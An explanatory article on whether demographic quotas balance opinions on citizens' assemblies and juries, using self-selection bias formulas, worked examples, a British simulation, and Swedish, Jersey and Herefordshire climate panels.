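# Do demographic quotas balance opinions on deliberative panels?

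## How panels are selected, and how one can match the census and still lean

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people who meet for several days to learn about a public question, discuss it and recommend what should happen. Organisers pick the members partly by lot. Citizens' juries do much the same with fewer people, and Deliberative Polls bring a larger group together and record its opinions before and after the discussion. All of these are panels: groups of ordinary people who deliberate on a question and give a judgement. (A survey panel, a standing list of people who answer questionnaires, is a different thing, though some of the same troubles arise there.)

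Selection by lot, or sortition, goes back to Athens in the fifth century BC and has recently returned to politics. An Irish assembly helped bring about the legalisation of abortion in 2018, and a year later the German-speaking community of Belgium founded a permanent chamber on the same principle. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) explain in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that if a panel has k seats, the population has n members, and everyone selected takes part, each person has a k/n chance of a seat. Any group that makes up a tenth of the population therefore gets, on average, a tenth of the seats. This applies to people who oppose wind farms or have never voted as well as to women and pensioners, and nobody has to list the groups beforehand.

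Real lotteries fall short of this because most people who are invited decline. Organisers therefore use quotas, which set a fixed number or range of seats for people with a given characteristic. Most are demographic quotas, based on characteristics that a census records, such as age, sex, education, ethnicity and region. Anyone can check the panel's make-up against the census, but it is much less clear whether the quotas also restore the balance of opinions. There is a simple arithmetical reason why they may not.

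### From the invitation to the first meeting

Organisers first write to or phone a random subset of the population. The people who accept form the pool, and the acceptance rate is their share of everyone invited. Flanigan and colleagues, who had talked to several of the non-profit organisations that run such selections, put it at 2 to 5%. Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, collected rates from about 1% for two American initiatives, AmericaSpeaks and CaliforniaSpeaks, up to 30% for the Australian Citizens' Parliament, where about seven in ten people still refused. Three assemblies on electoral reform had rates near the low end (7.4% in British Columbia, 6.2% in the Netherlands, 5.7% in Ontario), while British citizens' juries and Deliberative Polls had rates of around 20%. Jacquet warns that organisers calculate these figures in very different ways,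 so the ranking deserves little trust.

To find out why people decline invitations, Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had turned down one of three Belgian panels. One was the G1000, a one-day national gathering that a group of citizens organised in 2011, while the country had no effective government. The others were the G100, a local imitation in the municipality of Grez-Doiceau, and the Climate Citizens Parliament of the province of Luxembourg. All three had acceptance rates of about 3%, and none paid its participants. Interviewees gave six reasons, three of them often: they wanted to keep their free time for family or work, they had something else on that day, or they doubted that the panel would have any effect. Less often, they felt too ignorant to discuss politics, disliked groups and feared the judgement of strangers, or rejected politics altogether as a game that elites play with the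 public.

Refusing because of a scheduling conflict, such as a wedding, presumably has little to do with a person's opinions, so these refusals shrink the pool without tilting it. But people who refuse because they think politics is a sham, or that they know too little to have a say, differ from volunteers in ways that bear on a political discussion, and may do so whatever their age or schooling. None of the six reasons is a view on the topic itself. This doesn't settle whether such views play a part, because Jacquet spoke only to people who had refused and were willing to give a researcher at least 45 minutes, which probably leaves out some of the most alienated. The topic's complexity may also matter. In *Addressing Self-Exclusion in Upscaled Mini-Publics*, a study of the European Citizens' Panels of 2021–2022, Ballangé (2025) argues that inequalities of education, gender and social background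 often grow when panels move up to the regional or transnational level, especially when the subject is complex.

The pool, then, rarely looks like the country. Organisers ask everyone in it about the relevant characteristics and set a lower and an upper limit on the seats for each category. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 100-seat panel for Wisconsin, with 30 to 36 college graduates and 64 to 70 people without a degree. Their example also includes an attitude quota (a quota on an opinion): 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. They say that quotas usually include some measure of political opinion. Party preference, though, is only a rough guide to what people think about the question the panel is discussing.

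Most quotas apply to one characteristic at a time. As Flanigan and colleagues point out, a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of young people but far too few young women.

A computer then searches the pool for a set of people who together satisfy every quota. Many organisers have used rules of thumb that eventually find a valid panel but don't control each person's chance of selection. In the real case that Flanigan and colleagues examined, such a procedure gave several members of the population less than half the chance that a pure lottery would give them. Newer algorithms make the volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) describes how organisers can then hold the final lottery in public. They publish an anonymised list of valid panels, usually 1,000, and draw one live,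 so any volunteer can count how many of the panels include her. The paper also discusses a weakness of one prominent algorithm, which lets a volunteer secure a seat by misreporting her characteristics. Equal chances among volunteers are worth having, but if the volunteers of a given age lean one way, an equal draw among them passes that lean on to the panel.

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members drop out. Assos and colleagues compared drop-out rates across 25 assemblies, 22 of them Canadian and three American. Rates were higher among the young, the least educated, indigenous people, racial minorities and people in less settled housing, so drop-out can leave a panel short of quotas it met at the draw. Organisers therefore keep alternates ready. Some select a whole duplicate panel and pay its members to attend the first day; others seat extra people from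 the groups they expect to lose. Assos and colleagues propose using data from past panels to estimate each member's probability of dropping out, and picking alternates accordingly. In their tests on real data, this restored the quotas better with fewer alternates. However, the alternates come from the same pool as the original members, and a 25-year-old who replaces another 25-year-old may well be keener on politics.

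### What can lean, and for what reasons

A panel leans when it differs from the public in a way that would tend to recur if the organisers repeated the whole selection. The difference can be in attitudes to the topic (such as support for a carbon tax), party support, or civic engagement (political interest, voting, volunteering and membership of associations).

A panel can be unusually engaged in politics without being partisan. In the studies that Jacquet reviewed, participants were more interested in politics than the public and more confident that they could influence it. They were also better educated, older and more often male, though by smaller margins than in more traditional forms of political activity. One forum in Louisiana drew people who were ideologically more moderate and who valued discussion. Engagement makes a panel lean on its topic only if engaged people think differently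 about that topic from unengaged people of the same age, sex and schooling. This varies by question, so comparing party support alone cannot show that a panel is balanced on its topic.

Panels differ from the public for four reasons. The first is chance, which makes any small group drawn by lot differ from the country. The second is missed quotas. For the Luxembourg climate panel, the province sent 2,500 letters and got 75 volunteers. From these, a recruitment company achieved a fair spread of ages and places but ended up with 19 women and 26 men. Recruitment for the G100 went worse. Its organisers rang 115 random numbers, three of the people they reached took part, and the other 44 participants came through friends, family and advertisements. The third reason is drop-out, and the fourth is self-selection within each demographic group.

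Self-selection means only that people who differ from others of their own age, sex and schooling choose to take part.

More seats reduce chance error, a bigger pool makes quotas easier to fill, and good alternates can replace members who drop out. None of these corrects self-selection within the demographic groups, which also doesn't show up in a table comparing the panel with the census.

### The lean that a perfect match leaves behind

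Suppose that a panel meets its quotas exactly, for every combination of characteristics, and that nobody drops out. Survey statisticians have a formula for the error that can remain. Give each person in the population a willingness ρ, the probability that she accepts if an invitation reaches her, and an opinion y, which equals 1 if she supports some measure and 0 if she does not. More willing people turn up in the pool more often, so the pool's expected level of support is an average of y in which each person counts in proportion to her ρ. Subtract the plain average of the population, and what remains is approximately

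$$\text{lean of the pool} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\rho, y)}{\bar\rho}$$

where ρ̄ is the mean willingness. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives this expression for web surveys that anyone can join, and notes that it also holds when researchers invite a random sample and some people refuse. That is the situation of a panel.

Perfect quotas give each demographic group its correct share of the seats. Inside each group the same self-selection goes on as before, so the formula applies group by group:

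$$\text{lean of the panel} = \sum_g W_g \,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_g(\rho, y)}{\bar\rho_g}$$

W_g is the share of the population that belongs to group g, for instance one half for the young. Cov_g(ρ, y) is the covariance of willingness and opinion within that group. It is positive if supporters are more willing to come than opponents of the same age, negative if they are less willing, and zero if they are equally willing. The mean willingness ρ̄_g is the group's acceptance rate. Dividing by it matters because a gap of one percentage point in willingness skews the panel much more when two in a hundred people in the group accept than when half do.

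The survey equivalent of quotas is post-stratification, in which researchers reweight answers so that each group counts according to its share of the population. In 2008, Brick and Jones derived expressions for the bias that remains after this reweighting, as Flores Cervantes notes in *A More Unified Statistical Approach to Nonresponse and Weighting Adjustments* (2016). Flores Cervantes also points out that, under the basic formula, even a weak correlation between willingness to respond and opinion can produce a large error if willingness varies a lot from person to person.

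In a hypothetical country, half the public is young and half is old. Among the young, 60% support a measure, and among the old, 40% do, so overall support is 50%. When invited to join a panel, 2% of young supporters and 1% of young opponents accept, as do 4% of old supporters and 2% of old opponents. An organiser sends 10,000 invitations to a group that mirrors the public exactly, then fills 100 seats, 50 for each age group.

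| | Invited | Acceptance rate | In the pool | Expected seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young supporters | 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 37.5 |
| Young opponents | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 12.5 |
| Old supporters | 2,000 | 4% | 80 | 28.6 |
| Old opponents | 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 21.4 |

Of the pool's 220 members, 140 (63.6%) are supporters. A panel with perfect age quotas is expected to have 66.1% supporters, so the quota slightly increases the lean, from 13.6 percentage points above 50% to 16.1.

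The formula gives the same answer. Among the young, dividing the covariance of 0.0024 by the mean willingness of 0.016 gives a lean of 15 points, so 75% of young volunteers are in favour, compared with 60% of all young people. Among the old, dividing 0.0048 by 0.028 gives 17.1 points. The average of the two leans is 16.1 points.

The quota makes things worse here because two distortions had partly cancelled each other out. Old people are overrepresented in the pool and are on the whole less favourable, which pulled support down a little while self-selection pushed it up. The quota removes only the downward pull. If the two age groups' opinions were swapped, so that the old were more favourable, support in the pool would be 69.6% and the quota would lower it to the same 66.1%. Which way a quota moves the result depends on facts about the groups that an organiser may not know.

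Only the ratio between supporters' and opponents' acceptance rates affects the panel's lean. Doubling every acceptance rate in the table still gives a panel at 66.1%. A higher acceptance rate therefore doesn't reduce the lean by itself, but it does limit how large the lean can be. Bethlehem calculates that with a response rate of 70%, roughly that of the official Dutch surveys of the time, the error cannot exceed 0.65 standard deviations of the opinion in question. At the Belgian panels' 3%, the same formula gives a limit of 5.7 standard deviations, which is wider than the whole scale for a yes-or-no question, so a panel with an acceptance rate that low could have any lean or none.

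### Chance error and lean

Chance variation, by contrast, shrinks as a panel grows. If the public were evenly split on a proposal, support among randomly drawn panels of 100 people would have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100). About two in three panels would show support between 45% and 55%. The standard deviation would fall to 2.5 points with 400 people and 1.6 points with 1,000.

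The lean remains 16.1 points. A larger panel, which advocates of Deliberative Polls prefer, would only tend to land closer to 66%. Bethlehem describes a Dutch web survey from 2006 that about 170,000 people completed, or about 1.3% of the adult population. Despite its size, by his worst-case measure its error could be 13 times that of a much smaller random survey with a 70% response rate.

Supporters who are twice as willing as opponents are an extreme case. If they were only 1.2 times as willing in both age groups, the panel's expected support would be 54.4%. On 100 seats, that lean of 4.4 points is smaller than one standard deviation of chance variation, so nobody could detect it by comparing a single panel with an opinion survey. It would show only over many panels, as the chance differences averaged out and the lean remained. A single panel that matches the public within a few points is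 therefore evidence against a large lean, but provides little evidence about a small one.

### When demographic quotas do work

Demographic quotas remove the lean if opinion and willingness to take part are unrelated within each group, because every covariance in the formula is then zero. This happens when supporters and opponents of the same age, sex and schooling are equally willing to take part, or when everyone in a group has the same opinion.

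Suppose instead that 1.6% of the young and 2.8% of the old in the same public accept, whatever their opinion. The pool still has too many old people, and support in it is 47.3%. Age quotas bring the expected figure back to exactly 50%. In a case like this, the quota fully corrects the lean, so demographic quotas are not merely cosmetic.

Bethlehem writes that surveys seldom have variables related strongly enough to the opinion under study to correct the bias. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) addresses the same problem, which has misled election pollsters even when their samples matched the census. It proposes using signs of reluctance among people who did respond, such as interviewers' notes on how cooperative they were, to extrapolate to those who did not. A panel organiser could perhaps try something similar. The G1000's recruiters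 rang hesitant people several times, and the opinions of those who agreed late might hint at the opinions of those who never did.

Flanigan and colleagues address self-selection more directly. Their algorithm gives each volunteer a chance of selection roughly in inverse proportion to how likely she was to volunteer. With the true rates from the example, young opponents would get four times the chance of old supporters, and the expected panel would be split 50 to 50. But organisers can't observe those rates because they have no data on the people who refused, so Flanigan and colleagues estimate them by comparing the pool with a public survey. The estimate can account only for characteristics that both sources record. If age is the only one, the estimated rate is 1.6% for every young person and 2.8% for every old one, and the panel is again 66.1% in favour. If both sources also record opinion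 on the measure, the correction can work, but so can a simple quota on that opinion.

Even then, the method assumes that everyone is at least slightly willing to take part. Flores Cervantes doubts this for surveys, where some people never answer, and the Belgian interviewees who regarded every consultation as manipulation may belong to a similar group. Giving volunteers extra weight can't make up for people who would never have come, unless the volunteers who share their recorded characteristics also share their views.

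## Two Swedish panels and a British simulation: demographic quotas with and without an attitude quota

Sweden held its first two national panels in 2023 and 2024. The organisers of the first, on food, used only demographic and geographic quotas. The organisers of the second, on climate, also set quotas for party choice and worry about climate change. Tim Daw, a sustainability researcher at Stockholm University, compared the members of both panels with the Swedish public. His comparison is a rough real-life test of whether an attitude quota removes a skew in opinion that demographic quotas leave.

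### The food panel and the climate assembly

The Swedish Food Agency opened the food panel in April 2023. Digidem Lab's *The Swedish Food Agency organises the first Swedish citizens' assembly!* (2023) reports that the organisers selected about sixty members by gender, education, age, place of residence and type of municipality. The members were to meet four times that spring to work out what needed to change for everyone to eat healthily, affordably and sustainably.

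The climate assembly met from March to May 2024 and dealt mainly with transport. The research programme Fairtrans ran it and describes the recruitment in its final report for 2021–2025. A survey firm invited 7,000 randomly chosen residents, and nearly 500 (about 7%) applied. The applicants filled in a short questionnaire, and an algorithm picked 60 of them to match the country on demographics, geography, party support and climate concern. Members attended for two weekends and five evenings and were paid more than members of the food panel. According to *Climate Assembly in Sweden*, they each received 8,000 kronor (about 715 euros) plus travel costs.

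*Who's in the Room?*, a conference abstract by Daw, compares the answers that members gave before deliberating with answers to the same questions in national surveys, so nothing the members learned at the meetings can explain the differences. Daw counted how many differences were statistically significant, which by convention means that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

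Members of the food panel differed significantly from the public on 9 of 16 questions. They were more concerned about the climate and more in favour of government intervention. These differences are directly relevant to the panel's job, which was to recommend changes to a government agency, but comparing opinions at the outset can't show whether they altered the recommendations.

The climate assembly met almost all its quotas, and its members differed significantly from the public on only 3 of 26 questions. They were keener on involving citizens in climate policy, felt more able to do something about the climate themselves, and were more hopeful that the green transition would create jobs.

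### One score for many answers

Counting questions one by one can mislead, because people who give a "green" answer to one question tend to give green answers to others. Daw therefore also used principal component analysis, which condenses many related answers into a few scores. If a person's answers are x₁, x₂ and so on, the first principal component is a weighted sum

$$z = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_qx_q$$

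where the squares of the weights add up to 1. The method picks the weights that make z vary as much as possible from person to person. If the questions asked about a flight tax, a meat tax and worry about warming, for example, people who wanted strong climate policy would probably end up at one end of z and people who wanted none at the other.

In the national survey for the food panel, this score accounted for 42% of the variation in answers, and the panel's scores differed significantly from the public's. In the survey for the climate assembly, the first component accounted for 35%, and Daw found no significant difference between the assembly and the public. The climate assembly was therefore balanced on the main dimension of disagreement, but it could still have differed from the public on particular questions, since 65% of the variation lies outside that dimension.

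However, the climate assembly's scores did not include the most extreme scepticism about climate policy found in the national survey, which was also missing from the food panel. The assembly did include milder doubters. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *New report presented in parliament* (2024) mentions several participants who were sceptical of certain measures at first and later changed their minds.

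Chance could account for part of this gap. If 2% of Swedes held the most extreme views, a random panel of 60 would miss them about 30% of the time, and two such panels would both miss them about 9% of the time. A large national survey will also nearly always include people with more extreme views than anyone in a group of 60, so comparing the two ranges tends to make a small panel look narrow. Chance would be a much weaker explanation if the missing fringe were 5% of the population, since only about one random panel in twenty would miss it. Daw attributes the absence to persistent selection bias. This is plausible because people who think climate policy is nonsense have little reason to spend two weekends on it, but the strength of the evidence depends on the size of the fringe.

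### How much of the improvement came from the attitude quota?

Two panels aren't enough to show how much of the drop from 9 in 16 to 3 in 26 came from attitude quotas, because the topic, pay, quotas and questions all changed between them. Higher pay could reduce a lean by itself if it brings in people who don't care much about the subject. Daw credits the better match to the added quotas and the higher pay together.

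The Swedish organisers have data that could help explain the panel's balance, because applicants to the climate assembly stated their party choice and climate concern before the algorithm selected the members. If the nearly 500 applicants were much more worried about the climate than the public was, the balance on that question came mostly from the quota. If they already resembled the public, the balance would be due to the pay or perhaps the invitation.

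At the 5% threshold, even a panel with no lean would differ "significantly" from the public on one or two of 26 questions on average. If the answers were unrelated, it would differ on three or more about 14% of the time, and the food panel's nine differences out of 16 would be practically impossible by chance. But the answers are related, as the first component shows, so a panel that happened to draw a few too many green-minded people would shift on many questions at once. The nine differences are therefore weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be.

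Even so, self-selection would predict two of the climate assembly's three remaining differences. People who think citizens should help shape climate policy, and that their own actions count, have more reason to accept an invitation to a citizens' assembly. Among the Belgians Jacquet interviewed, doubt that a panel would have any effect was a common reason for refusing. Neither party choice nor climate worry captures this attitude, and the quotas did not correct for it.

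With only 60 members, chance variation can also hide a real lean. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, a panel has to be about 13 percentage points off for the difference to be significant. A test on one panel would detect a true lean of 10 points only about a third of the time. The 23 questions without a significant difference may therefore include several moderate leans. By the same reasoning, the significant differences in the food panel were probably not trivial, though Daw's abstract reports only how many there were, not their size.

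The organisers imposed the match on climate worry, so it is not evidence of anything. The first component probably tracks climate worry closely, so a good match there is only a little more informative, and Daw calls the better result unsurprising. He was also evaluating a climate assembly project that he had led, though he reports the missing sceptics as plainly as the improvement. Only 49 of the 60 members took part throughout and voted at the end, and drop-out may have upset the balance.

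On balance, the food panel is decent evidence that demographic quotas can leave a panel's opinions on its topic considerably skewed. The climate assembly is consistent with attitude quotas correcting most of such a skew, but it can't show how much of the improvement they caused.

### Drawing the same panel many times

A simulation can change the quotas and hold everything else fixed, which the Swedish organisers could not do. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) ran such a simulation in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, alongside an experiment on which candidates people feel would represent them. They used 1,151 British respondents from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. Each respondent had stated seven demographic characteristics (gender, age, type of area, ethnicity, disability, education and region), a party, and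 a level of concern about climate change. On climate change, 38% were very concerned, 44% fairly, 15% not very and 4% not at all.

From these respondents, Kalayci and colleagues drew 250 panels of 40 people under each of four rules. The first rule was a plain lottery. The second added quotas on the seven demographic characteristics, the third added a quota on party, and the fourth added one on climate concern. Each quota allowed one seat above or below its target. For climate concern, the targets were 15 members who were very concerned, 17 fairly concerned, six not very concerned and two not at all concerned.

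To measure how far a panel was from the full set of respondents on climate concern, they used the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell}\left|s_\ell - u_\ell\right|$$

Here s is the share of the panel at concern level ℓ, and u is the share of all respondents at that level. Suppose there were only two levels, with half of the respondents worried and half not, and a panel of 40 had 24 worried members and 16 unworried ones. The panel's shares would be 0.6 and 0.4, each 0.1 away from the respondents' 0.5. The two gaps add up to 0.2, and half of that is 0.1, the fraction of seats (four out of 40) that would have to go from worried to unworried members for a perfect match. Without the halving, each of those seats would count twice, once as an extra worried member and once as a missing unworried one.

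| Quotas | Mean distance | Seats out of 40 | Range of the middle 90% of panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0939 | 3.8 | 0.031–0.172 |
| Seven demographic | 0.0945 | 3.8 | 0.028–0.185 |
| Demographic and party | 0.0910 | 3.6 | 0.037–0.165 |
| Demographic, party and concern | 0.0353 | 1.4 | 0.015–0.060 |

Seven demographic quotas did not improve the balance of climate concern, and adding party lowered the mean distance by only 0.0035. Judging by the spread of the panels, each of the first three averages is uncertain by about 0.003, so the differences between them may be due to chance. A quota on concern cut the distance by 62% compared with the plain lottery. A large reduction was almost inevitable, because the quota excludes panels with large distances. The remaining error comes from the one-seat tolerance and from rounding, since 3.7% of 40 seats is about 1.5 people.

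Kalayci and colleagues repeated the exercise with panels of 20, 40, 60 and 80 people, with tolerances of zero, one and two seats, and with another way of constructing the panels. Wherever the quotas could be met, a concern quota did better than the plain lottery. Demographic quotas, with or without a party quota, did better than the lottery in some cases and worse in others.

### Why party was such a poor substitute

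Party had a weak effect even though British voters divide by party on the climate. In this sample, 69% of Green supporters were very concerned, compared with 15% of supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party. Kalayci and colleagues measured the association between party and concern with Cramér's V, where 0 means no association and 1 means that party fully determines concern. The result was 0.261, which they call moderate. They had picked climate concern as a relatively favourable case for the idea that party might stand in for it.

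There was also a theoretical reason to expect some benefit. Kalayci and colleagues cite Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2019) for the point that quotas may indirectly protect a characteristic they don't list, provided that it is spread unevenly across the groups they do list. The textbook formula for stratified sampling shows how uneven the spread has to be. Let p be the share of all respondents who are very concerned, p_g the share among supporters of party g, W_g that party's share of the respondents, and k the number of seats. If each party gets its proportional number of seats and a lottery fills them, then, leaving rounding aside, the variance of the very concerned share on the panel is

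$$\frac{1}{k}\left[\,p(1-p) - \sum_g W_g\,(p_g - p)^2\right]$$

Without quotas, the variance would be p(1 − p)/k. The party quota subtracts the sum from p(1 − p), and the sum grows as the parties differ more from the average. In the British sample, p(1 − p) is 0.235 and the sum is 0.026, so the quota removes about 11% of the variance. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, falls by less, from 7.7 percentage points to 7.2 on a panel of 40 seats. To halve the standard deviation, party would have to account for three quarters of the variance.

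The same calculation gives a gain of 8% for the not very concerned, 6% for the not at all concerned and 2% for the fairly concerned. Cramér's V is 0.261, and its square, 0.068, is a weighted average of these four figures. Party therefore accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in concern, so a party quota should lower the typical error by about 3.5%, or about 0.003 on the distance scale, which is close to what the simulation found. Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia's result and the simulation agree that a party quota helps with climate concern in principle, but that the parties are too mixed for it to help much.

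The problem is clearest with unconcerned people, whom a party quota could easily leave off a panel. Of the 43 respondents who were not at all concerned, 23 supported Reform UK, but those 23 made up only 13% of Reform's 172 supporters, and another 26 were very concerned. A panel of 40 would have about six Reform seats. If a lottery filled them from among Reform's supporters, there would be a 42% chance that none of the six was in the "not at all concerned" group. Labour supporters, the largest group, split almost evenly between very and fairly concerned, with 34 not very concerned and four not at all.

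### What the simulation leaves out

The benchmark is the 1,151 respondents, not the British public. They were an opt-in sample of Prolific users, and about three in five had a degree, well above the national share. The quota targets also came from the respondents' own shares, so the demographic quotas had no surplus of graduates or pensioners to correct, whereas a real pool usually has one.

Nobody in the simulation could decline a seat, either. Under each set of quotas, the algorithm gave every respondent the same chance of selection, 40 in 1,151, so over many draws the average panel has the same mix of concern as the respondents. The lean relative to this pool is therefore zero, and the distances in the table are all chance error. The simulation shows that demographic and party quotas are poor proxies for a quota on concern, but it does not measure self-selection.

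The party figures can still suggest how well a party quota would correct for self-selection. Suppose the 1,151 respondents were the whole public and very concerned people were twice as willing as everyone else to join a panel, whatever their party. They make up 37.8% of the public but would make up 54.9% of the volunteers, an overrepresentation of 17.1 points. Perfect party quotas would lower their expected share of seats to 52.9%, which is still 15.2 points too high. The quota would remove only about a ninth of the overrepresentation, because most of the self-selection happens among supporters of the same party.

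A quota on concern would by definition remove all of this lean as the questionnaire measures it, but it would not balance opinions within each answer category. Two of the 40 seats would go to people who say they are not at all concerned. If the volunteers in that category are mostly people who seldom think about the climate, and those who regard climate policy as a fraud stay at home, the panel will meet its quota but still lack the second group. This may have happened in Sweden, where the assembly almost completely met its quota on climate worry but the most extreme sceptics were absent.

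## British climate assemblies: climate concern and party support

British organisers routinely set quotas on climate concern because so few unconcerned people volunteer for climate assemblies. In 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a not-for-profit company that recruits panel members, told a committee of Jersey's parliament that registrations for every climate assembly it had seen were severely skewed towards people who were more concerned about climate change. The Foundation gave no figures for the other assemblies, but it had little reason to exaggerate a problem in its own line of work, and the committee published figures for Jersey.

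### Who registers for a climate assembly

Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, held a 45-member assembly in 2021 on how to become carbon neutral. *Climate Change Citizens' Assembly process* (2021), a report by the Environment, Housing and Infrastructure Scrutiny Panel, describes how members were selected. Letters went to 9,000 households and just over 450 people registered, a response rate of 5%, compared with the 2 to 4% the Foundation normally expects. Only nine of those who registered gave an answer other than "very concerned" or "fairly concerned" about climate change. The target for that group was 15%, which the Foundation had taken from an Ipsos MORI survey.

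These figures allow a rough estimate of the self-selection. If each household is treated as one person and 15% of them were unconcerned, then nine of 1,350 unconcerned people registered (0.7%), compared with 441 of 7,650 concerned people (5.8%). On these assumptions, concerned people were between eight and nine times as willing to take part. In the hypothetical country used earlier, supporters of a measure were only twice as willing as opponents, which was enough to skew a panel by 16 points.

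Nine is a small number, so the ratio is imprecise. The 15% is also uncertain, since islanders may not think like the people Ipsos MORI surveyed, and no census measures climate concern. But even if only 5% of islanders were unconcerned, concerned people would still have been about two and a half times as willing to register.

The quota corrected most of this. If the organisers had drawn 45 members from the pool without regard to concern, they could have expected one unconcerned member. The selection algorithm picked seven of the nine unconcerned people in the pool, and six remained after some people dropped out. The target was 6.8. On paper, 87% of the assembly was concerned, compared with a target of 85%.

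To achieve this, the organisers had to seat most of the nine unconcerned volunteers, who each had a 78% chance of selection, compared with about 9% for the 441 others. The lottery therefore did little to choose among the unconcerned, and the assembly got most of those who happened to volunteer. The committee also worried that nobody could check whether people had described their concern truthfully. This worry makes sense, because a keen environmentalist who guessed how the system worked could have made her selection about nine times as likely by ticking "not very concerned", though there is no evidence that anyone did.

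The Foundation also combined "not very concerned", "not at all concerned", "other" and "don't know" into one category, because the last three were too small to fill separately. All six members in this category could therefore have answered "not very concerned" or "don't know", and the quota would still have been nearly met.

A separate British climate jury also had trouble recruiting people at the unconcerned end of the scale. *Details of jury recruitment*, a supplement to a study of that jury, reports that nobody who responded was "not at all concerned". The organisers tried to recruit extra people who were "not very concerned", but one of them dropped out before the start. To keep the jury from being too concerned overall, the organisers then took fewer "very concerned" people than the national figure implied (47% against 52%) and filled the gap with people who were "fairly concerned".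 This lowered the jury's average concern towards the public's, but the jury still had nobody who was "not at all concerned". A jury with no sceptics and fewer enthusiasts can match the public's average concern, but it will hear a narrower range of views.

The demographic quotas were also hard to fill. No respondent lived in the countryside, so every juror was urban. Nobody without qualifications responded, and 47% of jurors had level 4 qualifications (roughly, some higher education), compared with 34% nationally.

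The organisers had matched political affiliation well at the draw, but several Conservative supporters declined to take part when contacted. Labour supporters ended up with 30% of the seats, compared with 24% nationally. The percentages are consistent with a jury of 30, which would make the Labour surplus about two seats, too few to mean much by itself. The timing of the imbalance matters more, because it arose after these Conservatives had volunteered and been selected.

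### Too few Conservatives in Herefordshire

Herefordshire, a rural county on the Welsh border, held its Citizens' Climate Assembly in January 2022. Herefordshire Council's *Citizens' Assembly* reports that the organisers invited 14,400 households and chose 48 people. People argued about the members' opinions in the local papers. Chris Bailey, a resident, wrote to the Ross Gazette that only 520 people had responded and that 98.7% of them were "concerned or very concerned" about climate change. Tom Lord, the director of the Sortition Foundation, answered another critic in a letter reproduced in Equality by Lot's *Sortition Foundation answers criticism regarding the Herefordshire Climate Assembly* (2023). He wrote that over 80% of the members had been concerned beforehand because the wider population felt the same way at the time.

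Both men could be right, because Bailey was describing the pool of people who registered and Lord the assembly after selection. Bailey gave no source for his figure, but it is close to Jersey's 98%. If it is accurate, about seven unconcerned people registered. If all seven had received seats, 41 of the 48 members (85%) would have been concerned, which fits Lord's account.

Lord's defence concerns only climate opinion. Rachel Coxcoon, a researcher at Lancaster University, studied the assembly's political balance in *Are local Climate Assemblies politically representative of the macro-public they represent* (2024). She sent the members a follow-up survey and compared their stated political identities with the political make-up of Herefordshire. She found significantly fewer Conservative voters than a representative assembly would have had.

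Her test uses the hypergeometric distribution, which applies when someone draws people from a group without putting them back. Suppose a group has N people, K of them Conservatives, and n people are drawn at random. The probability that exactly x of those n are Conservatives is

$$P(X=x)=\frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The denominator is the number of possible sets of n people. The numerator is the number of those sets with x Conservatives and n − x others. Adding the probabilities for x and every smaller number gives the chance of drawing x or fewer Conservatives by luck.

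In a made-up example, half the county votes Conservative, 30 of the 48 assembly members answer the survey, and 11 of the 30 say they are Conservatives, rather than the expected 15. Whether this is surprising depends on whether N refers to the county or the assembly. If the 30 are a random draw from the whole county, the chance of 11 or fewer Conservatives is about 10%, which is unremarkable. If they are a random draw from an assembly with exactly 24 Conservatives among its 48 members, the chance is 1.8%. It is much lower because 13 of the 18 members who did not reply would then have to be Conservatives.

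Unlike the first calculation, the second tests whether the assembly, as seated, had the right number of Conservatives, which is how Coxcoon words her conclusion. But a shortage could be due to chance rather than a systematic lean. Even with no self-selection, the number of Conservatives among 48 members would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 in this invented county.

Survey non-response could also have produced the shortage. In the invented example, a perfectly balanced assembly would give the same result if 46% of its Conservatives and 79% of everyone else replied to the survey. That gap is wide for people who had attended the same meetings, but it is not implausible, since Conservatives who disliked the recommendations may well have ignored a researcher's questionnaire about them.

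Asking members about their politics afterwards could also make the group look less Conservative than it was when it met. Conservative support in national polls fell steeply during 2022, so some members who voted Conservative in 2019 might have stopped thinking of themselves as Conservatives by the time they replied. The assembly itself might have changed a few minds.

For these reasons, the other half of the study is stronger evidence. Coxcoon also examined recruitment data from three more recent climate panels and found that Conservative voters "systematically 'under-volunteered'" compared with supporters of left-leaning parties. Recruitment data describe people before the panel meets, so neither the discussions nor non-response to a later survey can explain the pattern. A shortage that recurs in several pools is also hard to attribute to chance.

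On the other hand, Conservative voters in Britain are older and more rural than average, so quotas on age and place might offset some of their shortage in the pool. The Herefordshire survey suggests that a good part of the shortage can remain after selection. Each half of the study covers a gap in the other, but neither measures how much of the political lean remains after typical demographic quotas.

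The Conservatives selected for the climate jury later dropped out, which supports the same conclusion. However, the jury could be one of Coxcoon's three panels rather than a separate case, as its recruitment record is in Lancaster University's repository.

All of these panels dealt with climate, so it is unclear whether Conservatives were avoiding the subject or the format. If the subject puts them off, a panel on social care or road safety might not have the same problem, but if they distrust citizens' assemblies in general, every panel would need to watch its party balance. Coxcoon, Willis and colleagues (2025) offer some support for both explanations in *A quantitative analysis of politically right-leaning residents’ attitudes to climate assemblies*, Coxcoon's doctoral thesis. Drawing on several climate assemblies and a new survey, they find that political identity shapes both people's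 willingness to take part and their views on how organisers should design the process.

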